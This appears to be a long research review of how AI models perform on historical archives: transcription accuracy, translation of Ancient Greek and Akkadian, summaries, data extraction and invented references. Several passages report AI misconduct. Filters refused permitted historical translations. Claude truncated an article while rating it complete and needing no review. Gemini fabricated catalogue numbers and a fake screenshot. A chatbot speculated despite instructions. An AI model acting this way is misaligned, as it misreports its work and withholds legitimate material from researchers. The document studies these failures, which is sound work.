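Running the test ten times adds little evidence, because Gemini produced almost the same text each time. The result therefore makes frequent invention on such documents very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about occasional failures. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* compared Gemini 3 Pro's output on these pages with that of two other recent models and again found no hallucinations. The three models shared 33 errors, including two small insertions and five deletions. Humphries adds that only a couple of years earlier, models sometimes invented whole sentences and paragraphs.

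#### Differences between models

Lee and colleagues found large differences between models reading identical pages. They shuffled the letters in some words and then counted errors in the words they had left alone. Qwen3-VL-4B made errors in 2.93% of these untouched words, compared with 0.40% of words on normal pages. Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 0.41%, compared with 0.35%. If old spellings have a similar effect, a page full of them could make a small model less accurate even on ordinary words.

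Gardella and colleagues tested only programs that can run locally, so weaker models may explain much of the difference between their results and those for English. But even Gemini 3 Pro invented lines in nine of the 20 Latin cases, so a strong model can evidently be reliable on one kind of document and invent text on another.

#### Prompts and legibility

Zhang and colleagues told Gemini to guess when unsure, which may have encouraged it to invent text. But models also invented text for the Uruguayan pages when instructed not to, so the wording of the prompt alone does not seem to determine whether they do this. None of these studies ran one model on the same pages with both instructions, which would show how much difference the wording makes.

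Poor legibility is a good explanation for words that models invent where the microfilm is ruined, but it doesn't explain why they add names to clear lists or swap names in legible print. Microfilm alone is not enough to cause invention, since 13 of the 50 English pages also came from microfilm, although the Uruguayan scans may be considerably worse.

#### Language and layout

Language probably explains little of the contrast between the English and Spanish projects. The Uruguayan and Cuban documents are both in Spanish, but the main complaints about them differ. A reader who commented on Humphries and Leddy's results found that Gemini does extremely well with clear handwriting in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and concluded that the difficulty of the handwriting matters more than the language. In the Latin records, the effect of language can't be separated from the effects of the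 script and its abbreviations, because all three make the text harder to read.

Layout may better explain the omissions in Havana. Another commenter, who found that Gemini can skip whole lines, also rated it poorly on text in margins or between lines. Entries in a prison register record much the same details for each person, so a model might transcribe those and move on to the next prisoner, skipping a note of a death or second offence added at the end. This is speculation, and nobody has tested it by giving one model the same entries with and without such notes. The English papers also had some marginal notes and insertions, and the prompt asked Gemini to include them.

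How people check a model's output could also affect which failures they notice. Comparing it with a complete ground truth reveals both additions and omissions. In everyday use, people find the errors they routinely look for. The Havana team expects errors and has several people check its pages, so it may notice omissions that other projects overlook.

### Archives that need to keep their pages private

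Gardella and colleagues tested only local models because the Berrutti Archive is too sensitive to send to an outside company. They did so even though Uruguay's national human rights institution had authorised publication of the 175 test pages, which reviewers had selected to exclude sensitive personal information. The study therefore can't show whether Gemini, GPT or Claude would have made the same mistakes.

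A false name can do the most harm in files about victims of state violence, and an archive may have to process those files on its own computers. The best evidence that a model can transcribe without inventing text comes from Gemini, which runs on Google's servers, and from English documents. The archive can't assume that the result applies to a local model reading the archive's files.

Local software is not always less accurate, however. Dahl and colleagues built a pipeline from language models running on their own server, and it recovered more physicians than the Gemini 2.0 Flash workflow did. But the pipeline used text that Microsoft's cloud service had extracted from the images, so it would not satisfy a strict privacy rule. When they replaced that service with open-source OCR, the share of physicians recovered fell by 2.4 percentage points for the 1921 edition and 2.3 for the 1912 edition.

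Training on similar documents can also help, as it did for the small *CHURRO* model and for Zhang and colleagues' recognizer. But people must first transcribe and check the training pages. For the Latin records, an expert needed at least an hour to transcribe a case of about 15 lines and another 15 minutes to check it.

A local model also remains available as long as the archive keeps a copy. Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, so Dahl and colleagues can no longer rerun that workflow with the original model to find out why it missed a particular physician.

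## How far can model translations of old languages be trusted?

Three leading models from 2025 translated an argumentative Ancient Greek text well enough for a reader to follow it, but all three failed badly on passages that mentioned many minerals and plants. A reader who knew no Greek would have had trouble telling the good translations from the bad ones.

### Why translations are harder to check

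A reader who knows no Latin can still partly check a Latin transcription against the image, for instance by seeing that a name begins with M or that a line is missing. But checking a translation requires knowledge of the original language. Fluent English is not a sign of accuracy, because a model produces it whether or not it has the meaning right.

An old text also has no single correct translation. In a Greek medical text, *pepsis* can be translated as "concoction" or "digestion", and *energeia* as "activity" or "function". Scholars still disagree about the exact meaning of some terms, such as *chalkitis*, a copper compound. A score that counts differences from one published translation, as the character error rate does with a reference transcription, would therefore penalize many good translations.

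### Three models on Galen

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists judge translations directly against the Greek. They chose two works by Galen, a second-century CE physician. *On Mixtures* explains a theory of bodily qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a book of recipes, mostly for plasters, that nobody had translated into English.

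The team took ten passages of about 220 words from each work and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced 60 translations. At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had written it, then met to resolve their disagreements.

They used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme for grading translations. It separates errors of terminology from errors of accuracy, such as mistranslations, additions and omissions. Each error also has a severity, which sets its penalty: 0 points if neutral, 1 if minor, 5 if major and 25 if critical. The score is then

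score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words

One critical error in an otherwise perfect 300-word translation lowers its score by 8.3 points, to 91.7. The team counted 95 or more as a high pass, 87 to 95 as a low pass and anything lower as a fail, so this translation would get a low pass. Under a second, stricter rule, any translation with a critical error failed. That rule suits readers who don't know Greek, since they can't find the error themselves.

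| Model | *On Mixtures*, mean | Drug book, mean | Drug passage 8 | Drug passage 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 74.9 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 81.2 | 21.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 83.4 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| All three | 95.2 | 79.9 | 29.2 | 38.5 |

Passages 8 and 10 account for most of the 15-point gap between the two books. Without them, the drug book's mean rises to 91.4. Gemini did best on passage 8 and worst on passage 10, so choosing the model with the best average would not have guarded against a poor translation.

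The gap in reliability is harder to dismiss. Even in the other eight drug passages, the "good" part of the drug book, nearly half of the translations (11 of 24) contained at least one critical error, compared with 4 of the 30 translations of *On Mixtures*.

#### Rare words

About three quarters of the errors in the models' translations of the drug book involved terminology. Of the 57 critical errors, 20 concerned mineral compounds and 15 concerned plants. Some of these terms also puzzle specialists, but others have plain English equivalents, such as *chartēs* (papyrus) and *elelisphakos* (sage). The models gave a wrong or partly right word, or wrote the Greek term in English letters without explaining it.

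To measure rarity, the team looked up each passage's vocabulary in a collection of 10 million words of mostly literary Greek. A term counted as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times. Rare terms made up about 40% of passage 8 and 43% of passage 10, but less than 24% of every other passage. Across the ten drug passages, scores fell almost linearly as the share of rare terms rose, with a correlation of −.97.

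The two failed passages produce much of that correlation. Without them it weakens to −.71, and with only eight passages left, this could be chance (p = .051). Rare terms made up 19.3% of both passages 5 and 7, yet every model made a critical error in passage 5 and none did in passage 7. Rarity is therefore a good warning that a translation will fail badly, but it doesn't reliably predict serious mistakes in ordinary passages. No passage fell between 24% and 40%, so the study can't show the level of rarity at which translations begin to fail.

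The prompt may have made the errors harder to see, because it asked for only the translation, with "no explanations", and left the models little room to mark doubtful terms. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest telling models to transliterate such terms and add a best guess in brackets, as human translators do, but they did not test this. Notes would also help where the Greek itself is faulty. The only available edition of the drug book, from 1827, contains errors, and the team warns that models may confidently translate nonsense that a human translator would flag.

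#### Had the models seen the published translations?

The models might have done better on *On Mixtures* because they remembered its English translations. One piece of evidence is BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. It averaged 33.3 for *On Mixtures* and 17.1 for the drug book. This gap barely narrowed when the team left out the worst passages, although the experts' scores for the two texts became nearly equal. The models' wording was evidently closer to the published translations than quality alone would explain.

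However, BLEU compared the model output with two published translations for *On Mixtures*, but with only one, written by the team, for the drug book. A second reference makes matches more likely. The scores for *On Mixtures* were also well below the 50 or more that the team would expect from copying.

The average score of 91.4 on eight drug passages with no English translation to remember is the strongest evidence against memory as the main explanation. Memory may still have added a few points to the score for *On Mixtures*. The two books also differ in subject, so a clean test would need a drug book with a published translation or a theoretical work without one.

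#### Can automatic scores replace the experts?

The team compared the experts' judgements with seven automatic scores. Across all 60 translations, the correlations ranged from .32 to .75. On *On Mixtures* alone, they were all between −.10 and .13, so the scores could not tell an excellent translation from a merely good one. Most of the overall agreement came from the drug book's very bad translations, and even those could get ordinary scores. COMET, in this table, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations:

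| Translation | Experts | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug passage 8, GPT-5 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 6.4 |
| Drug passage 10, Gemini | 25.2 | 75.6 | 17.6 |
| Drug passage 6, GPT-5 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 9.1 |
| Drug passage 6, Claude | 97.9 | 76.7 | 13.8 |

COMET gave Gemini's failed translation and GPT-5's very good one almost the same score, and BLEU scored the failed one higher. An archive that used either metric to decide which translations to publish could easily choose the wrong ones.

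### Does genre matter in Akkadian?

The translations of Galen's two books suggest that a model's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another, even when both are by the same author. Researchers have made a similar claim about Akkadian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia that scribes wrote in cuneiform on clay tablets.

Gutherz, Gordin and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Akkadian to English with neural machine translation*, trained a small network solely to translate Akkadian. Their 8,056 texts included 2,997 royal inscriptions and 2,003 administrative letters. They expect translations to be more accurate in more formulaic genres, and they expect the number of training texts in each genre to matter too. Both expectations are reasonable, since a formula that appears in hundreds of inscriptions is easy to learn.

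An expert judged 32 of the network's translations and found 14 usable as drafts, 13 unusable, and 5 that made sense in English but had the wrong meaning. One of those five had nothing in common with the source except the word "house". The paper describes the sample both as random and as chosen for notable features, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

The network also reproduced the style of each genre, which surprised the team. This makes a translation pleasant to read, but a sentence that sounds like a royal inscription may still be wrong. Names are a particular risk because many Akkadian names are short sentences. The network may translate a name's meaning as ordinary prose, so the English no longer names the person or temple.

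In *TabletCraft*, a paper on a newer system, Wang (2026) makes the stronger claim that genre is the dominant factor in Akkadian translation quality, and that systems trained on royal inscriptions do much worse on commercial letters. As evidence, the paper cites a shared task, a contest in which teams work on the same data. In that contest, which Gordin, Sahala and colleagues (2025) describe in *EvaCun 2025 Shared Task*, teams had to reduce words to their dictionary forms and predict missing words. They did not have to translate, and the results are not broken down by genre, so the citation doesn't support the claim. Wang's own test doesn't support it either, because it consists mainly of royal inscriptions and leaves out the commercial letters.

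A later contest did test translation of Old Assyrian, the dialect of those letters. *Deep Past Challenge*, an account of its results, reports that the best teams stood out more for careful preparation of small, messy datasets than for clever modelling. That fits the idea that a system needs examples of the texts it will translate, but it isn't a comparison of genres. Such a comparison would require scoring a single system separately on royal inscriptions and merchants' letters.

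In the 2025 contest, the one team that tried to predict missing words on broken tablets got 21% exactly right. Some of its other answers may have been acceptable restorations, but a translation that fills a break without marking it will probably often be wrong there.

### How reading errors get into the English

Galen's text and the Akkadian texts were already typed. Many archives want to translate photographs directly into English, where a model may mistranslate a sentence because it misread a letter.

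Bui, Arafat and colleagues (2026), in *When Simpler Is Better*, tested this on 1,383 lines from medieval manuscripts of Ovid, Catullus, Cicero and Quintilian. The translator was GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024. They gave it the image alone or with various aids, and compared its English with a published translation using ChrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. These are the scores on the 1,003 lines that every arrangement completed:

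| What GPT-4o received | ChrF |
|---|---|
| Image only | 19.68 |
| Image and automatic transcription | 26.00 |
| The same, with automatic corrections | 25.83 |
| The same, with dictionary entries and similar texts | 25.38 |
| The same, with both additions | 25.58 |
| Expert transcription, no image | 27.87 |

Providing an automatic transcription improved the translations a lot, but adding anything more did not improve them further. GPT-4o mistranslated one line of Ovid both with and without a transcription. The published translation is "Then pressing with buckler and hard knees the breast of Cygnus". From the image alone, GPT-4o produced "You, with a deceitful heart, always pondering cruel things." With the transcription and corrections, it produced "And when I shall speak, pressing my knees, the first hearts are hard."

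The second attempt preserves traces of the misreading. In another run, GPT-4o copied out the Latin it had been working from. Where the manuscript has *clipeo*, "with a shield", the copy has *cum dixero*, "when I have spoken". It also has *prima cordia*, "first hearts", for *praecordia*, "breast", which the scribe had abbreviated. An odd sentence like this might at least send a reader back to the manuscript. The version from the image alone is further from Ovid but looks less suspicious.

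Translations based on TRIDIS, which wrote out the scribes' abbreviations in full, were better than those based on TrOCR, which kept them (ChrF 24.93 against 22.81), even though TRIDIS had a higher character error rate (44.7% against 35.1%). Much of TRIDIS's apparent error probably came from expanding the abbreviations, which makes the Latin easier to translate. This is another reason to keep both an abbreviated and an expanded text, as Clérice and colleagues recommend.

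A perfect transcription raised the ChrF score by only 1.9 points. Bui and colleagues conclude that translation is now a bigger obstacle than reading, and that loose, literary reference translations lower the scores. The Ovid line supports the second point, because the published English names Cygnus and the Latin does not, so a faithful translation would lose points for leaving him out. But ChrF is also too crude to show how often a misreading changes the meaning, and no expert marked these translations the way specialists marked the Galen ones.

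The same study tested whether GPT-4o had memorised the published translations. When the team named the author and work and asked for the exact published wording, the model reproduced only 0.2% of the eight-word sequences in that wording. Like the fill-in test that Crosilla and colleagues ran on handwriting datasets, this result is evidence only against word-for-word recall.

Retrieved texts can have a similar effect even when the model has not memorised a translation. For a line of Catullus, adding dictionary entries and similar texts turned a muddled translation into "You have come. O joyful news to me!", almost identical to the published version. The collection of similar texts may well have contained that translation, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the system would translate an unpublished manuscript.

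### Sentences that the model refused to translate

GPT-4o also refused 1.3% of lines when given the image alone, and almost 24% with the weakest transcription and automatic corrections. Bui and colleagues think its safety checks wrongly flagged garbled Latin as an attack, or historical names as private data.

Refusals are more serious when they depend on what a document describes. Osman Agha of Timișoara, an Ottoman subject, spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his memoir in 1724. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, sent 755 sentences from the memoir to Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time. The model failed to translate 208 of them on the first attempt and translated 34 of those on the second, which left 174 sentences, or 23%, untranslated. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14 to 23%, but its detailed counts give 23% for these sentences and 19% for a German translation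 of the same memoir.

The German test suggests that the cause was the text's content rather than its language. German is far more common in training data than Ottoman Turkish, so it should have fared much better if the language were the problem. The blocked sentences also clustered by subject. For example, those that Gemini's filters rated as sexually explicit came largely from the part about Osman's relationship with an Austrian noblewoman.

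Some blocks came from misread text. In one sentence, Osman's captors take him to a blacksmith's workshop and put him in shackles. The Ottoman word for workshop, *kerhâne*, means "brothel" in modern Turkish, and the filter rated the sentence as sexually explicit. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the error was apparently in the filter. The filters also blocked an account of Austrian officers shooting some of their own soldiers for murdering Muslims.

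Turning off the filters did not recover everything. Gemini still refused to translate a sexual passage about a fifteen-year-old girl until Tekgürler changed her age to twenty. Companies have good reasons to block such text in general, but a historian needs to know that the passage exists.

A refusal is easy to notice when a person sends one sentence and gets nothing back, but much easier to miss when a program skips to the next sentence after an error or a model translates a whole book. The translated memoir of Osman's captivity would then be missing much of the violence, and a reader could conclude that he had been treated fairly well.

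It is unclear whether current models still do this. Tekgürler also tested later models, including Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but reports only their translation quality, not how many sentences they blocked. No one seems to have published a repeat of the count with a newer model. An archive can run its own test by sending a model numbered sentences from its most violent documents and checking that every number comes back with a translation.

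### An early case for using them anyway

A translation can be useful even when it is not reliable enough to quote. In an early experiment, *Translating Latin demonology manuals with GPT-4 and Claude*, the historian Benjamin Breen gave chatbots a passage from a demonology manual that the Jesuit Martin Delrio published in 1599. He pasted in the text from Google Books without correcting its OCR errors. The passage discusses the "noonday demon" of Psalm 91 and quotes Hebrew and Greek as well as Latin.

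GPT-4's translation helped Breen make sense of the passage but had trouble with the Hebrew. He thought Claude 2's was the best, partly because it explained obscure names in brackets. It also handled one OCR error better. The software had read the long s in *incursu*, "attack", as an f. Bing's chatbot, which used a version of GPT-4, translated the resulting "incurfu" as "from the bending [of the sun]", while Claude translated it as "incursion".

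On another point, though, Claude seems to have reversed Delrio's meaning. Delrio discusses a Hebrew word whose sense depends on its vowel marks, and cites Exodus 9:3 as a parallel. In Bing's version, the vowel marks Delrio prefers give "death or pestilence", while in Claude's they give "demon" and specifically not death or plague. The verse in Exodus is about a plague on Egypt's livestock, so Bing's version is almost certainly right. Bing's version also included a note that "incurfu" and the vowel marks were unclear, and these were the two places a reader most needed to check.

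Breen mainly wanted help finding things in long texts. For his first book he had spent months skimming medical manuals for mentions of foreign drugs, sometimes finding only one or two in 600 pages. When he asked Claude for a table of demons with page numbers from long stretches of Delrio, some of the page numbers were wrong, perhaps because the printed ones were smudged. But one that he checked led him to the right passage. He concluded that such systems would be extremely useful as "a tool. Not a replacement." A wrong page number wastes a few minutes of a historian's time, but quoting Claude's sentence about the plague would attribute to Delrio the opposite of what he argued.

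## What goes wrong when models summarise archives or extract data from them?

Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of the source, so a model that writes one has to select which facts to keep, how to connect them and what kind of story they make. Any of these choices can mislead a reader even if the model has read every word correctly. There is little quantitative evidence on this, because the historians and librarians who describe bad summaries mostly give examples rather than count unsupported statements.

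### One prisoner in five sentences

Take an imaginary entry in the style of the Havana prison registers:

> José Morales, free, cigar maker, 24. Brought in 3 May 1841 by the ward captain, accused of theft. Second offence. Fever, to the infirmary 9 June. Released 2 July. Brought in again 30 August.

A model might turn this into five sentences. A historian could then mark each one as read from the entry, inferred from it, or unsupported:

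| Sentence in the summary | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| José Morales was a free cigar maker aged 24. | Read | The entry gives all of this |
| He had been in trouble before. | Inferred | "Second offence" implies it |
| Poverty drove him to steal. | Unsupported | The entry gives no motive, and the theft is only an accusation |
| He caught a fever in prison and recovered. | Read, then inferred | The fever is in the entry, but the recovery is a guess based on his release |
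| Once free, he went back to making cigars. | Unsupported | The entry has nothing about his work after prison |

"Second offence" leaves little room for doubt, but the other inference is less safe because a prison might release a man who was still ill.

These labels don't show what a summary omits. The summary leaves out Morales's return to prison on 30 August, so its last sentence looks like a reasonable ending. A summary can also mislead through its wording. "Despite a fever, he won his release" uses only events from the entry, but "despite" and "won" make them sound like a struggle he overcame.

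### The Havana biographies

When Sanjurjo and his colleagues asked models to draft biographies of the men and women in the real registers, the drafts kept following one plot, in which a person faces adversity, strives and finds redemption. None of their changes to the prompt removed it. The registers record repeat offences, transfers between jurisdictions, fever, and releases without comment, but rarely redemption.

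One of the people Sanjurjo studies is Candelario Villafaña, a free Black tobacco grower from Santiago de Cuba. He was sentenced in 1836 to two hundred lashes and ten years in Melilla, a Spanish enclave in North Africa. Sanjurjo sees the sentence as a mixture of two penal codes, one for counter-revolution and one for slavery. A biography that treated the sentence as an obstacle to overcome would shift the reader's attention from the law to Villafaña's character, and we can learn very little about his character from a sentence.

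The cause may be similar to that of misread words. Published biographies are mostly about people whose lives make a good story, so a model trained on them is more likely to write a hopeful ending than to stop at "released". A register entry also contains only a few facts, so the model has to add material to fill a page. This is a guess, since Sanjurjo doesn't test any explanation. He also doesn't count the biographies that contained false statements, so it isn't clear how much of the plot came from invention and how much from emphasis. Either way, someone reading a thousand of these biographies could mistake the repeated plot for a pattern in the lives of Cuban prisoners.

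### Names, dates and places

When models extract data, they mostly fill columns with names, dates and places, which are the hardest things to predict from the surrounding words. This makes extraction riskier than it looks, even though, unlike summarising, it uses fixed columns and requires no narrative.

American University reports that two historians tested a customised version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a plantation's tourist register from the 1930s. The model misread 12% of the dates, 27% of the names and 36% of the locations. These figures are second-hand, and the university does not say whether a name with one wrong letter counted as misread.

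*Reading for Structure* is a historian's first-hand account of what appears to be the same project. The book is a guest register for 1933 to 1935 from the Hermitage Plantation, near Savannah, Georgia. Hundreds of people wrote its thousands of entries, each with a date, a name and a home town. Without detailed instructions, the model invented names and merged separate entries. The historians then described the columns, told it not to guess, and asked it to flag uncertain entries. The output became usable, although people still had to correct names and locations. The word "customised" suggests that the percentages describe the model's work after such instructions, but neither account confirms this.

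If the three kinds of error were independent of each other, fewer than half of the lines would be completely right:

0.88 × 0.73 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41

The share could be as high as 64% if the errors tended to fall on the same badly written lines. Ditto marks may partly explain why locations did worst. If the software misreads one visitor's town and five companions each wrote a ditto mark, that one mistake can produce six wrong locations.

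*Reading for Structure* argues that "good enough" data can answer many questions, such as where the visitors came from. That is reasonable if the remaining errors are random, because they would blur a map of home towns without changing its general shape. But a model's language prior could turn unclear names of small towns into well-known cities, and the map would then exaggerate how many visitors came from cities. This matters for the Hermitage register because many of its visitors came from northern cities. Human editors reviewed the output, so the finished data should be much more accurate than the raw percentages indicate, though neither account gives an error rate for it.

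The percentage of names a model gets wrong also doesn't show how wrong they are. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription* describes a test on a 1941 tree-planting form bearing the name Percy Trieglaff. Gemini 3 returned "Percy Brieglaff", Claude returned "Charles Darby Jeffry", and Copilot returned "Conservation Camp Forestry". Each would count as one wrong name, but someone searching for "Percy" might still find the first and could not find the other two.

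#### A database of British shipping

A much larger project has used AI to extract data from port books, in which English customs officials recorded ships and their cargoes. According to the University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain’s vast historic shipping trade* (2026), the team scanned about 100,000 pages and recorded hundreds of thousands of voyages. The historians trained specialist software on the officials' handwriting and on changes in spelling over the decades, then checked its output by hand. The lead researcher, Craig Lambert, says the extraction would have taken years without AI.

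The announcement gives neither an error rate nor the share of the data that people checked, so it shows that the method works at this scale but not how accurate the result is. It also doesn't identify the software, which may not be a language model.

Some of the project's findings would hold despite a fair number of mistakes. Coal appears in more than 101,000 cargo entries, more than any other commodity, and scattered misreadings are unlikely to change its rank. The list of more than 3,000 ports is more sensitive to errors, because a misread place name could add a port that never existed. The count of over 500,000 animal skins imported in 1696–97 is also more sensitive, because reading a single entry of 500 skins as 5,000 would add 4,500 to the total.

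### Correct readings in the wrong place

Software can read every character of a register correctly and still produce false data. *TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to extract election returns from an 1894 Iowa register. The software treated the line for Union township as a heading, so the totals for Delaware County were too low by exactly that township's votes.

They then tested several programs on tables of old election returns, counting separately how many digits each program read and how many figures it put in the right cell:

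| Software | Pages | Digits right | Figures in the right cell | Columns entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Clean | 99.0% | 83.7% | 11 of 30 |
| PaddleOCR | Clean | 98.1% | 81.4% | 9 of 30 |
| Tesseract | Clean | 90.9% | 69.0% | 3 of 30 |
| docTR | Poor | 71.0% | 19.0% | 0 of 77 |
| Amazon Textract | Poor | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0 of 77 |

Textract, a commercial service, read more digits than docTR on the poor pages but put only one of 1,494 figures in the correct cell. It had read nearly all such pages in the volume sideways.

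These programs are recognizers, so the rates don't apply to language models, but language models do make the same kind of error. Someone had added a column by hand to the Nebraska planting form, and only Gemini 3 recorded it correctly. The other models ignored the column or put its contents under the wrong heading.

A different kind of error can arise in the directory of American physicians that Dahl and colleagues digitised, which prints each town once, as a heading above its physicians. If software misses the heading for Chetopa, Kansas, it assigns all of Chetopa's physicians to the previous town, even if it spells every name correctly. The gaps between the extraction methods were widest in the county field in both editions, and also in the city field in 1921, as one would expect if headings caused many of the errors.

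The most accurate single method was a rule-based script that AI coding agents wrote. For 1921 it recovered 97.45% of the entries in the manual copy, about three percentage points more than the Gemini workflow. Combining the two raised this to 98.28%. So for a register with a regular format, a language model may be more useful for writing the extraction program than for doing the extraction. These percentages measure agreement with the manual copy, whose own error rate is unknown. Processing for the Gemini workflow cost about €0.03 per page, against €14.70 for manual copying, but the Gemini figure excludes the time people spent on engineering and review.

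### Tagging people, places and companies

Historians also use named entity recognition, in which software marks the names in text that is already typed, to trace a merchant or a trade route through thousands of pages. In Active History's *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (2026), the doctoral student Jacob Polay describes running 100 pages of early modern text through 15 systems and comparing their tags for people, places, commodities and organizations with tags made by hand.

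spaCy, a free tool that humanities researchers often use, scored 20%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. Gemini also produced more than 450 false entities, or over four per page. Polay calls these hallucinations, but it is unclear how many were absent from the pages and how many were real words that did not deserve a tag.

A typical error was to tag the "East-India Company" as a place called "East India". A map of the results would then show the trading company as a busy location, and the company would be missing from the list of organisations. Such errors don't cancel out in a larger collection, because the systems made the same mistake with the same name each time. They also tended to miss rarely mentioned people and places, which for many historians are the most valuable finds.

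Polay then trained a small open model, which scored 82% and never put an entity under the wrong type. The post describes this as roughly 10 percent better than Gemini, although the scores are 15 points apart. Because Polay both chose the training examples and ran the test, his model may have learned his tagging habits as well as the language of the period. A test on another historian's documents would help show how much each contributed to the score.

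He designed the model to miss a name sooner than add a false one. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, also considers lost information preferable to fabricated information. It reports that models' transcripts were often fluent and broadly accurate but less reliable for the names of people, organizations and places. Preferring omissions makes sense for an index of names, where a false entry sends readers looking for someone who was never there, but less sense for a count of prison deaths, where every missed death lowers the total.

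### Catalogue records and newspaper articles

An error in a catalogue can hide a document from the people who need it. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes Digital Maktaba, a project to build an AI-assisted library around a collection of Arabic-script works in Palermo. In one test, a model had to classify a passage using a fixed list of categories. The passage mentioned Abū Bakr, ʿUmar and ʿAlī, three of the first four caliphs, but the model filed it under Christians living in Islamic lands. A reader interested in the early caliphs would not look in that category, so they would neither find the passage nor be able to report the mistake.

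Another output in the test was partly in Chinese and included a label that was not on the list. Software can automatically reject a label like that, but not the category for Christians, which was on the list and could be correct for another text. Without a fixed list, ChatGPT invented categories. When the project told it that the collection was multilingual, it proposed headings such as "Sīrah in Azerbaijani". *Sīrah* is the biography of the Prophet Muhammad, and Islamic libraries don't divide it by language. The team also told a customised GPT-4 chatbot to answer "I don't know" when it lacked information, but the chatbot still often speculated.

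El Ganadi chose these cases to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how common each type is. She does cite tests at the Library of Congress in which language models did fairly well on some parts of a catalogue record but reached only about 26% accuracy on subject headings. Accuracy was judged against what professional cataloguers would assign. A heading can differ from a cataloguer's choice and still be reasonable, so the share of headings that would mislead a reader was probably well below 74%.

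Models can also shorten text they were asked to copy. Mauermann and Oberbichler (2025), in *LLM Biases*, asked six models to extract complete articles about the 1908 Messina earthquake from German newspapers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often replaced part of an article with "[…]", even when told to omit nothing. In one case it cut off a doctor's eyewitness account, rated the result four out of five for completeness, and indicated that no human review was needed. With another article, it correctly identified that the newspaper text itself broke off.

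Companies have since replaced these models. A person reading the article would notice the brackets, but a program searching thousands of extracted articles for a victim's name would not detect them.

### References to records that do not exist

People also ask chatbots which documents exist. A chatbot that doesn't search the catalogue can only produce references that resemble the ones in its training data. Unlike the models in the cases above, it has no document to work from, so this is a different failure from a bad summary.

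Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes a typical case. The family historian Lyn James used the free version of Gemini to trace the Beaton family of Dorset. Its answers included three wills, and she found two of them in the UK National Archives' online catalogue. For the third, Francis Beaton's, Gemini gave her four reference numbers in turn, but all four belonged to other men's wills, including that of a Lazarus Swett.

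James then asked for an image of the search result. Gemini generated a fake screenshot of the catalogue, with a fifth wrong number and "Archives" misspelled. When she questioned it further, it produced a long apology that described how it had guessed the numbers. That description is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of what the program did. The catalogue is much better evidence that the references were wrong.

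The numbers were real, so checking only that a reference existed would not have exposed the error. James also had to compare the catalogue's description with the will she wanted. In *Make a records enquiry*, The National Archives now asks people who use chatbots to verify references in the catalogue before they write in.

Some archives offer their own AI assistants, which search the digitised documents before answering and link to the ones they used. This makes an invented reference less likely, but a reader still has to open the document to check whether it supports the answer.

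Invented references also take up archivists' time. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of these contain invented citations. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, says that staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book would normally appear in other libraries' catalogues, but an unpublished letter may be listed in only one place or not yet listed at all. In its *Important notice*, the archive of the International Committee of the Red Cross warns readers about invented catalogue numbers. It adds that failing to find a reference does not mean the organization is withholding the record.

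## Can errors be found automatically?

A historian found 76% of the errors in a set of English transcriptions by comparing the output of three models and rereading only 4% of the words. The comparison could not reveal the remaining errors because all three models had made the same ones. Other automatic checks are good at finding pages where something has gone badly wrong, but much worse at finding a single plausible word that should not be there.

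### What error rates leave out

The character error rate (CER) counts edits regardless of how they affect the meaning. On a 1,500-character page, a transcription with 15 harmless one-letter misspellings has a CER of 1%, while one whose only error is a surname that the model replaced with another, changing four letters, has a CER of about 0.3%.

15 / 1,500 = 1%

4 / 1,500 = 0.27%

The transcription with the wrong surname scores nearly four times better, although it is the only one that names the wrong person.

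CER is also a poor guide to how long a text will take to correct. FromThePage points out that reading "Renée" as "Renee" or as "8enée" gives the same CER of 20%. A proofreader will see the 8 immediately but may never notice the missing accent. Some measures count a substitution as five times as serious as an insertion or deletion, but they would still score these two errors the same, because both are substitutions.

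CER counts some differences that readers can't see. *Learnings from Building a Machine That Reads Luhmann's Handwriting Good Enough* (Aslander, 2026) describes an amateur project to transcribe the index cards of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The error rate seemed to be 32% until Aslander noticed that the reference transcriptions contained 250,751 invisible thin spaces. Correcting for these lowered it to 15.6%.

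One improvement is to report different failures separately. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests models on 2,165 pages from old natural history books, distinguishes misread letters from text invented on nearly empty pages and from endless repetition. But every such score needs a ground truth, so it measures how a model did on a sample that people have already transcribed and can't be used to find mistakes on a page that nobody has checked.

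#### When the score is too harsh

Error rates can also hide improvements. Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, worked with letters of the American union leader Samuel Gompers, which survive as poor office copies. They trained small language models to correct Tesseract's transcriptions and tested them on 1,000 letters that volunteers had transcribed. Alongside the usual error rates they calculated precision, which ignores word order:

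precision = words in the output that match the ground truth / all words in the output

The table compares Tesseract with their most precise correction model and with two models that read the images directly:

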